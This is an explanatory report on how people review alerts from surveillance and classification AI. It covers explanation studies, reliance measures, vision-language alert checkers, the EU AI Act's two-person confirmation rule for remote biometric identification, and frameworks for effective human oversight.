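*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compares GradCAM with models that produce their explanation as part of the decision. BagNet scores small patches of the picture separately and adds up the scores, so its heatmap shows those scores. ProtoPNet stores ten typical image patches for each of 200 bird species and decides by how closely parts of a new picture resemble them. But an explanation that reflects the real computation can still make little sense to a person. When ProtoTree, a related model, rated how similar two patches were, its ratings had almost no correlation with people's ratings (0.06).

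In *X-MAN*, Szymanowicz, Charles and Cipolla (2021) built this kind of explanation into a detector for surveillance video. For each person and nearby object, the software calculates 112 numbers describing what the person is doing (such as holding or riding), what the object is and how large the person appears. It learns which combinations are normal for a camera and flags very unlikely ones. An operator can then read that someone is "holding a bicycle", that the closest normal event is holding a bag, and that the bicycle is the unusual part.

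The explanation came with a loss of accuracy. On one standard collection of footage, the detector had an 84% chance of scoring an abnormal frame as more unusual than a normal one, compared with 97% for the best detector in the comparison. On a larger and more complex collection, the scores were closer, at 70% and 73%. These scores are from 2021, and newer detectors may not lose as much accuracy.

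Of all the kinds of explanation, a written reason can be the least connected to the decision. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes an experiment on fake reviews for which ChatGPT was asked to explain in under 50 words why a review was genuine, or why it was deceptive. The request already contained the answer, so ChatGPT only had to justify it. Software has the same problem if it sends a picture to a language model and asks why the picture shows a gun.

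### Accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice

Reliance on software is appropriate, by a common definition in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), when people agree with it when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. Researchers often measure these separately. Participants answer on their own, see the software's advice and then answer again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* gives two formulas, which it credits to Schemmer and colleagues:

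relative AI reliance = cases where the person starts wrong, gets correct advice and ends right ÷ all cases where the person starts wrong and gets correct advice

relative self-reliance = cases where the person starts right, gets wrong advice and ends right ÷ all cases where the person starts right and gets wrong advice

Overall accuracy can hide a change in these two rates. Suppose a reviewer judges 100 clips. On 20 of them she starts wrong and the software is right, and on another 10 she starts right and the software is wrong. Without explanations, she switches to the correct answer on 10 of the 20 and keeps her correct answer on 8 of the 10. With explanations, she switches on 16 and keeps only 4. Her accuracy rises by two percentage points, but she now follows the software's wrong advice on 6 clips instead of 2.

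In most of these experiments, the software is right more often than it is wrong, so people who simply agree with it more often will score better. This matters a great deal for alerts about rare events, because agreeing with an alert means accepting that the event is real. In Baltimore County, less than 1% of alerts justified calling the police.

In the invented camera network, the reviewer passes 95% of real alerts and 5% of false ones. If explanations raised those rates to 97% and 10%, twice as many false alerts would get through, and the share of confirmed alerts that are real would fall from about 15% to 8%. An explanation that improves accuracy in a laboratory could therefore make decisions in a control room worse. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes limited research on whether measures of appropriate reliance are valid across different fields.

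### Cattle farmers and drone networks

Very little of the evidence comes from people who watch cameras for a living. None of the experiments described here tested CCTV operators, drone crews or ward nurses responding to live alerts.

The study closest to this question is a small one on cattle, *Video Surveillance System Incorporating Expert Decision-making Process* (Hyodo, Saito and colleagues, 2023). Farmers want to know when a cow is about to give birth, because calves can die if nobody helps. The researchers' software watches barn video for signs such as a raised tail, frequent turning and aimless walking. Four farmers, a professor and a student each judged 18 half-hour clips on two screens. One screen showed the video and the probability that the cow was near calving. The other added charts of her posture, turning and movement, and a map of where she had walked.

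Five of the six participants preferred the screen with the charts. One farmer said the probability alone "does not tell us what we should do." The farmers generally had little use for the posture chart because they could see for themselves whether the cow was standing. Several participants liked the comparison of her movement with her normal behaviour, which they couldn't get from a glance at the video.

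The farmer who preferred the plain screen said that the charts often disagreed with what he saw. Hyodo and colleagues concluded that inaccurate information about the system's internal state could interfere with people's judgement and make them distrust it. But his distrust may have been justified, since a chart showing that a cow has been lying down when he can see her standing is a good reason to doubt the alert. The study reports what participants said and preferred, not how accurate their decisions were, so it can't show whether the wrong charts misled anyone.

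*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) did measure decisions, though not about video. It studied alerts about attacks on drones' computer networks, such as attempts to send them false signals. The 57 participants had experience with AI, but the paper doesn't describe them as drone operators. Each checked 20 verdicts from a detector, six of which were wrong. A third of the participants saw only the verdict. Another third had a dashboard of charts showing, for example, how much each measurement had affected the verdict. The rest could ask a chatbot about the same calculations.

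| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the detector | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched to correct advice after starting wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a correct answer despite wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final decisions that were correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation made people more accurate, but people with the chatbot scored barely above the 70% they would have got by agreeing with every one of the detector's verdicts. When the detector was wrong, they gave up nearly all of their correct answers. They also rated the chatbot as slightly more useful than the dashboard.

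With about 19 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the gap between 29% and 11% could easily be due to chance. The fall from 57% to 11% is much harder to explain by chance. The researchers made some wrong verdicts look confident and some correct ones look doubtful so that nobody could rely on the confidence score. This made the task harder than it would be with a well-calibrated detector.

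### Heatmaps and similar pictures

Researchers have used ordinary photographs to test heatmaps on many more people. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 members of the public looked at pictures that a classifier had labelled and decided whether each label was correct. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence score. Most also saw either a heatmap or the three training pictures with the same label that the classifier represented most similarly to the one being judged.

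| Shown with the confidence score | Accuracy on general pictures | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heatmap of the few pixels that produce the highest score | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap from unrelated software | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The unrelated software highlights whatever stands out in a picture, without using the classifier. People did about as well with its heatmaps as with GradCAM's, so GradCAM's connection to the classifier's computation apparently didn't help them. According to Nguyen and colleagues, heatmaps often highlight the main object whether or not the label is right.

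The similar pictures helped more with general subjects. When the classifier mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet, for example, people could see that real lorikeets had different colours. Eleven machine learning researchers took the same test, and the six who saw similar pictures scored 76.7%, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw GradCAM.

Similar pictures didn't help people with dog breeds in this test, probably because most people can't tell a Gordon setter from a mountain dog even side by side. About two-thirds of the labels were wrong, and half of those errors occurred because the researchers had altered the picture to fool the classifier. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered pictures and adjusted the results to match how often the classifier is normally right, people shown similar pictures scored 82.9% on dogs, slightly better than the classifier alone. An explanation can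 therefore look helpful or harmful depending on how many of the software's answers are wrong.

Heatmaps also looked better for general pictures after this adjustment. People scored up to 88.8% with heatmaps and 84.8% with only the confidence score, while the classifier alone scored 80.8%. But this classifier, whose labels are mostly right, is very different from a gun detector whose alerts are nearly all false.

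Kim and colleagues ran 19 online studies with 950 participants. In one, people saw a GradCAM heatmap for each prediction of a bird's species and judged whether the prediction was correct. They accepted 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. A reviewer who confirmed real and false alerts at those rates would be almost useless. If half of the alerts she received were real, only about 52% of the ones she confirmed would be real.

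The other explanations did little better. Even with ProtoPNet, the best of them, people believed 54% of the wrong predictions. In another test, people saw heatmaps for four possible answers and tried to pick the correct one. They were right 71% of the time when the classifier was right but only 26% of the time when it was wrong, about the same as guessing.

Kim and colleagues had no group without explanations, so their results can't show that the heatmaps made people believe wrong predictions. The participants also weren't bird experts and didn't see the species names. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes the tests of ProtoPNet and similar models for hiding some of the numbers the models use to make predictions. Showing those numbers might have helped, although Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because they found the full versions too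 complicated for participants.

People like explanations even when they can't use them well. On average, participants would switch to a system without explanations only if it was more accurate, by at least 6 percentage points for low-risk uses and 11 points for high-risk ones. An organisation that chooses software by asking staff which system they prefer could therefore end up with a less accurate one.

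### Doctors and a biased model

A 2023 randomised trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician looked at nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI model rated how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap on the chest X-ray.

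The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians were right about 73% of the time on their own. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them.

The researchers also trained some models to be biased. One rated pneumonia as very likely whenever a patient was 80 or older, and its heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs. Biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heatmaps did not help them recover. The mistake was visible in the heatmap, but a clinician had to realise that bone density was a poor basis for diagnosing pneumonia.

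In a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, heatmaps added little to the AI's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, reports that the neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The last increase was not statistically significant.

Heatmaps may be more useful to the people who maintain a detector than to those who review its alerts. Suppose a gun detector has learned to react to dark hoods because many of the gunmen in its training pictures wore them. A reviewer who has a single heatmap and a minute to decide whether to call the police might not recognize a red patch near someone's head as a sign of this error. An engineer without that time pressure could look at the heatmaps for 500 false alerts, find that most of them highlight a hood,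 and retrain the detector.

### Making an error cheaper to see

The results are less discouraging when the software's answer is easy to check. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argues that overreliance, or accepting wrong advice, is partly a choice, because people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right. On hard tasks, explanations reduced overreliance compared with the prediction alone, because they saved people much of the work. Overreliance rose when explanations were harder to understand and fell when people could earn a bonus for correct answers.

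This fits what the farmers said. The posture chart saved them no time, but the movement chart summarized half an hour of video they would otherwise have had to watch. It also fits the finding that the lorikeet pictures made the classifier's mistake obvious and the dog pictures didn't.

For an abandoned bag, the most useful explanation might be a clip of its owner walking away. The reviewer could check it in a few seconds, whereas finding it herself could mean searching several cameras. If the clip showed the owner standing just outside the first camera's view, the reviewer could cancel the alert. A heatmap over the bag would be much less useful because she can already see the bag.

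Good evidence for this approach is still limited. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) studied people who looked for fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, with AI advice that was right in 18 of 24 cases. The result in its title is encouraging, but each X-ray always came with the same correct or incorrect advice, so the X-rays with wrong advice may have been harder or easier to read than the others.

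Showing examples can also make people more likely to accept wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw examples switched to correct advice more often than people who saw which features had influenced the software. But when the advice was wrong, they gave up their own correct answers more often than people who saw no explanation. A gun detector that displays three pictures of real pistols beside an alert could make a phone look more like a pistol. Adding three pictures of phones that had caused earlier false alerts would give the reviewer a fairer comparison.

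### What a hundred experiments show together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone, with a standardised effect size of 0.64 (about 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium). But they did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of people or AI was better alone. Neither explanations nor displayed confidence significantly changed either result.

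Whether the person or the software was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the software was better, the combination did worse than the software alone, by 0.54. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the software 73%, while together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the software 73%, but together they scored only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

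This helps explain why review works well for some alerts in video monitoring and badly for others. A school safety manager who sees a boy eating crisps has more information about the scene than a gun detector does. A member of the public comparing two strangers' faces is usually less accurate than good face recognition software, and in the experiments described earlier, people overruled many of the software's correct answers. An explanation can't do much to change whether the reviewer has an advantage over the software.

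Vaccaro and colleagues' conclusion about explanations may be too pessimistic, because most of the experiments never told participants whether they had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback. With explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did 0.31 worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, although the plausible range ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

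No experiment in the collection compared the same task with and without feedback, so something else about those studies could have caused the difference. But feedback is a plausible cause. A reviewer who learns from it that alerts with a heatmap centred on someone's sleeve are nearly always false can use the heatmap to judge later alerts. Without feedback, she must guess what the heatmap means.

Reviewers rarely learn whether they were right to cancel a live alert. A control room that tests reviewers with staged alerts could tell them after each one whether they decided correctly. It could also test whether an explanation helps by showing it to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers and comparing how many real and false alerts each group passes.

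### Written reasons from vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images or video and answers in words, so it can write a reason for any alert, such as "a man draws a dark object from his waistband and points it at another person". This description is much easier to understand than a heatmap, but every detail in it may be wrong.

Fluency is part of why explanations can mislead reviewers. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work in which people tended to believe long, plausible explanations without checking closely whether they were accurate or logical. In the experiment on drone networks, the chatbot used the same calculations as the dashboard, yet chatbot users kept the fewest correct answers when the detector was wrong.

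*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found no such harm from written explanations, but also no help in catching errors. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without the explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations improved appropriate reliance overall by 2 to 4 percentage points, but the paper cautions that this does not show that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

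A written explanation could be particularly risky when the picture is poor. In Kabul, analysts who expected a bomb mistook a laptop bag for explosives. If software had described the bag as "a heavy package, handled with care", the description would have seemed to confirm what they already believed, even though it gave no information about the contents.

As with face matches, the reviewer can guard against being swayed by the software's explanation by recording her own answer before she reads it. This also lets the organisation measure how often the explanation changes her mind, and in which direction. The software can help by linking each claim to the frame that is supposed to show it, so that she can check, for example, whether a man draws an object at the fourth second.

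### Vision-language models that check alerts first

Companies also sell vision-language models that check alerts before a person sees them. NVIDIA's *How Vision AI Agents Reduce False Positive Alerts in Smart City Monitoring* describes a system in which an ordinary detector raises an alert and a vision-language model answers specific questions about the video. Operators receive only the alerts that the model verifies. NVIDIA, which sells the system, says this drastically reduces the burden on staff, but it gives no error rates. It also says the software can determine "the true intent of the action", which a camera cannot show directly.

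The idea is reasonable, because many of the false alerts in Paris and Cannes came from puddles, street furniture and outstretched arms, which a second model might recognize easily. In Cannes, where one officer per shift faced about two alerts a minute, even a mediocre checker could have made the work manageable.

But a checker can also cancel a real alert, and then no person sees it. In the invented camera network, the detector catches 90% of events. If a checker and then a human reviewer each pass 95% of the real alerts they receive, the system catches about 81%. The organisation may not notice the loss, because the operators' screens will look better. Sampling the cancelled alerts won't reveal much either, since only about one in 2,000 would be real.

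The benefit depends heavily on whether the checker and the reviewer make the same mistakes. Suppose the detector raises 100 false alerts for every 0.9 real ones, and the checker passes 5 of the false ones. If the reviewer passes 5% of those five, about three-quarters of the confirmed alerts will be real. But those five are probably the umbrellas and phones that look most like guns. If she passes half of them, only about a quarter of the confirmed alerts will be real.

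The checker can likewise repeat the detector's mistakes if it works from the same blurred frame, so it needs the longer clip or second camera angle that would help a person. It might also help to ask the checker what the man is holding, without mentioning that another system has labeled it a gun.

Whether the checker can replace the person depends on the cost of a false response. In this example, an alert that the checker passes has about a 15% chance of being real. Under the earlier costs, sending a guard immediately is better than paying for another review. If a false response is as costly as a miss, as it might be with armed police, acting immediately has an expected cost of about 850 units. Having a person review the alert first reduces this to about 53, provided she still passes only 5% of the false alerts.

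An organisation can avoid some of the risk by having the checker rank the alerts instead of cancelling them. Reviewers would see the most convincing ones first and reach the others when they had time, so a real alert that the checker ranked too low would be delayed instead of lost.

Before buying a checker, the organisation can run it on a few thousand past alerts and on staged events filmed with the same cameras. It should count the false alerts the checker removes and the alerts for real or staged events that it cancels, then give reviewers the remaining false alerts. If reviewers pass a much larger share of these than of ordinary false alerts, the checker has mostly removed the ones they would have caught anyway.

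## The European Union's rule that two people must confirm a match

From December 2027, organisations in the European Union that use certain face recognition systems will need two people to confirm a match before acting on it. The rule could stop nearly every false match that gets past a single reviewer, but it will stop few of them if both people make the same mistakes. EU countries can exempt their police from the rule.

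### What Article 14 requires

The rule is part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which came into force in August 2024. The Act doesn't ban the systems it calls high-risk, but it places duties on the companies that supply them (providers) and the organisations that use them (deployers). The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text on human oversight. A high-risk system must enable the people who oversee it, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", to:

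- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely

The provider builds some of these measures into the system, such as a working override button, and identifies others for the deployer to carry out, such as having enough staff to use the button.

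Knowing about automation bias may not protect reviewers from it, since the labels in the face-matching experiment seemed to sway even attentive volunteers. Article 14 also sets no limit on how many mistakes overseers may make. A reviewer could have all five abilities, use none of them, and approve every alert.

A provider can't avoid these duties by promising that a person will make the final decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that a system's purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and human involvement doesn't change that purpose. Providers can claim an exemption for software that does only a narrow or preparatory task, but adding a reviewer isn't enough to qualify.

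### Which systems need two people

Article 14(5) adds the two-person rule for "remote biometric identification". The deployer may not act or make any decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

According to the draft guidelines, a system counts as remote biometric identification if it meets three conditions. Its purpose must be to identify people from biometric data, such as their face or the way they walk. It must do so without their active involvement, typically at a distance, and it must compare their data with a reference database. Most of the examples below come from the guidelines and the European Commission's *Biometrics* page.

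| System | Does the two-person rule cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a burglar's face from private security footage | Yes | It meets all three conditions |
| Search for offenders' faces after an incident in a stadium | Yes | It meets all three conditions |
| Face check against a blacklist at the stadium gate | No | Visitors knowingly step in front of the camera |
| Comparison of a suspect's custody photograph with a database | No | The suspect takes part |
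| Software that follows a suspect by the colour of his clothes | No | It uses no biometric data |
| Detection of weapons or suspicious objects | No | It looks for objects |
| Detection of trespassers on railway tracks, or of missing people from drones | No | It looks for anyone at all, not a particular person |
| Detection of falls | Probably not | The guidelines' examples don't mention falls, but a fall detector doesn't need to identify anyone |

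The rule therefore depends on the technology more than on the harm a mistake could do. It would cover a shop that matches customers' faces against a list of suspected thieves, but not a gun detector like the one that led police to draw their guns on four boys at Kenwood. The Commission's reasons for treating remote identification as high-risk include discriminatory errors and the fear of being watched, which can discourage people from protesting. Gun detection causes less of that fear, but being held at gunpoint is just as harmful whichever kind of software made the error.

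The Act is stricter about live use. It bans police from identifying people in public places in real time, except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. London's watchlists, which can include people who are merely subject to court orders, would probably go beyond those exceptions. Police can legally search recorded footage in more cases, and the two-person rule applies even when they are only trying to identify an unknown person.

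However, EU or national law can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum from the rule by treating the requirement as disproportionate. This could remove much of the rule's value, because police made all the wrongful arrests described earlier. If many countries use the exemption, the rule will mostly bind private companies, whose mistakes are more likely to get someone removed from a shop than jailed.

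### When the rule starts

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the group of systems that includes remote biometric identification, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

A system is exempt if the provider first sold that model by then, unless its design later changes significantly. A shop could therefore install a camera system in 2029 without following the two-person rule if another customer had bought the same model in 2027 and its design hadn't changed significantly since. Public authorities, however, must make their older systems comply by 2 August 2030.

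The meaning of the rule is also unsettled. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Guidance on how to comply with the high-risk requirements is still to come, and it will need to explain whether "action" includes walking up to someone and asking his name. If "action" includes this, two people must confirm the match from the pictures before anyone can ask him, which is the most useful check.

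### What a second checker adds

Suppose each checker passes 5% of false matches and 95% of true ones, as the invented reviewer does. If the two checkers' mistakes are independent, both will pass 0.25% of false matches (0.05 × 0.05) and about 90% of true ones (0.95 × 0.95). If they make mistakes on exactly the same pictures, the rates stay at 5% and 95%.

Real pairs of checkers are likely to be somewhere in between, because some pictures are harder than others. The third row of this table assumes that one match in ten is hard. Each checker gets 41% of the hard matches wrong and 1% of the others, which still comes to 5% overall.

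| Who checks | False matches passed, of 10,000 | True matches passed, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 500 | 9,500 |
| Two checkers, independent mistakes | 25 | 9,025 |
| Two checkers, some matches harder than others | 169 | 9,169 |
| Two checkers, identical mistakes | 500 | 9,500 |

In the third row, the checkers never speak to each other, yet they pass nearly seven times as many false matches as simple multiplication predicts. Face searches probably produce many hard cases, because the wrong candidates look like the person being searched for.

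Whether the second check is worth the true matches it loses depends on how many matches are true to begin with. In London, about 980 of every 1,000 alerts were correct in early 2024. One checker with the error rates above would pass 931 true matches and one false match. A second, independent checker would almost certainly stop the false match, but would also reject 47 more wanted people. The second check is therefore worthwhile only if a mistaken stop is at least about 49 times as harmful as letting a wanted person go.

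Suppose police search recorded footage, and only half of the 1,000 matches are correct. The second checker would then spare about 24 innocent people and lose about 24 correct leads. The second check is much more worthwhile in this case, because a wrongful arrest can put someone in jail for weeks, while detectives who lose a lead may still solve the crime another way. So the rule makes most sense for the police searches that national governments can exempt from it.

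A third checker who decides only when the first two disagree could recover most of the lost matches, and would review fewer than one match in ten. If all three make independent mistakes, the group will pass 99.3% of true matches and 0.7% of false ones, both better than a single checker's rates. This appears to satisfy Article 14(5), since two people still have to confirm every match. But the organisation would have to fix the number of checkers in advance, because a detective who could ask up to ten colleagues would have a 9% chance of finding two who approved a given false match.

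### What makes two checks independent

Article 14(5) requires the two people to verify a match "separately" but doesn't define the word. The recital explaining the rule, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. A detective who picked a face from a list of 50 candidates could therefore count as the first checker, and a colleague at the next desk as the second.

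Several precautions would make their mistakes less likely to coincide:

- **Separate viewing.** Each person looks at the pictures on her own screen and records an answer before discussing them.
- **No sight of the first answer.** The first checker's answer could sway the second. Hiding it isn't enough if she receives only matches that he approved, because she can then work out what he decided. The software should send each match to both at once.
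- **Different information.** The second checker could see another camera angle or a more recent photograph. Better still, she could look for evidence of where the person was at the time.
- **No stake in the result.** Neither checker should be the detective who chose the candidate, since he already has a theory to defend.

Two people may also check less carefully than one would alone, because each expects the other to catch mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) maps the oversight of a hiring system with two official overseers and finds a risk of this kind, which it calls diffusion of responsibility. If having a partner made each checker pass 22% of false matches instead of 5%, the pair would pass about as many false matches as one careful person, even if their mistakes were independent.

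An organisation can test whether its paired checkers make independent mistakes by giving both of them the same 200 false matches from past searches, mixed with true ones. If each checker passes about ten of the false matches and their mistakes are independent, both would pass the same one only about once in every two tests. If they pass the same ten, the second check catches none of the first checker's mistakes. At 20 seconds per match, reviewing the false matches would take each person just over an hour.

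Such a test would also show whether the checkers have the competence that Article 14(5) requires. The Australian passport officers' results showed that experience alone doesn't establish competence.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. People often can't provide the oversight required, but the rules still make a flawed system look safe enough to use, because someone is supposed to catch its mistakes.

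The experiments on explanations and face matching give the first half of this argument a lot of support. Gaube and colleagues cite Green's point that people may sometimes be incapable of oversight at all. They also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

The French Olympic law required people to keep control of the software at all times, which helped make the experiment acceptable. During the Cannes film festival, however, officers never handled almost a third of the alerts.

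But Green's argument is much stronger against treating a reviewer's presence as proof that a system is safe than against having a reviewer at all. Baltimore County's reviewers correctly cancelled the Kenwood alert, and Queensland's government reviewers stopped about 23,000 pictures from becoming fines. Without them, those systems would have done more harm. The two-person rule could still encourage people to treat review as proof of safety, since two approvals on every match look reassuring even if the second person always copies the first.

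### What effective oversight would require of a control room

One reply to Green is to define what an overseer needs to succeed. Sterz and colleagues (2024) set out four conditions, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarizes. An overseer is effective only if all four hold.

| Condition | What a control room would need | A case where it was missing or at risk |
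|---|---|---|
| Causal power: she can prevent the harm | Her cancellation stops anyone who is already responding | Kenwood, where police came after reviewers had cancelled the alert |
| Epistemic access: she knows enough to recognize the risk | Video, other cameras, relevant records and the detector's past error rates | Kabul, where the footage couldn't show whose house the car had visited |
| Self-control: she is in charge of her own actions, and not exhausted, for example | Limits on shift length and on alerts per hour | Cannes, where one officer per shift faced about two alerts a minute |
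| Fitting intentions: she wants to do the job properly | No targets or other duties that reward a quick approval | The drone experiment, where checking the photographs cost participants steering points |

These conditions are useful for finding what is missing. Kenwood's reviewers knew enough and made the right decision, so training them to recognize guns better would not have helped. But a manager can't use the conditions to work out how many alerts an hour are too many. She would have to measure how accuracy changes as alerts become more frequent.

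Gaube and colleagues define effectiveness by results. Oversight works if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a control room can't demonstrate it by counting how many alerts people reviewed. They also divide the work into at least three layers, because one person looking at one alert can't correct everything:

- In real time, a reviewer confirms or cancels each alert.
- At the level of the whole system, someone studies the results over days or weeks and changes the threshold, the camera or the staffing.
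- For compliance, someone checks that the organisation follows the law and its contracts, and can require changes.

This is a better answer to Green than demanding more attentive reviewers. Cannes made such a system-wide change when it raised its threshold after the film festival. Someone in the control room would need the time and authority to make these changes, and to switch off a detector that can't be fixed.

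The framework is still mostly untested. Gaube and colleagues applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not to video surveillance. Applying it helped reveal unclear responsibilities, but they didn't measure whether people then caught more errors.

Faas and colleagues studied how overseers experience their work. In four workshops, experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer the system tended to grade badly. Some preferred to check the tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which shows that the work overseers find satisfying isn't always good oversight.

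The participants wanted to have a clear role, understand how the system decides, contribute meaningfully, and interact with colleagues and the system. Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with a theory of job design that calls for stimulation, mastery, agency, good relationships and tolerable demands. In a control room, this might mean rotating reviewers between tasks, telling them how they did on staged alerts and letting them report a camera that keeps raising false alarms. The workshops produced paper designs and did not measure accuracy. Grading exams is also very different from watching for a gun, which may never appear.

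Checkers' wish for contact with colleagues also conflicts with the two-person rule, because checkers who discuss a match before answering no longer give separate answers. They can record their answers first and discuss the match afterwards. The discussion would be most useful when they disagree, since one of them has probably noticed something the other missed.
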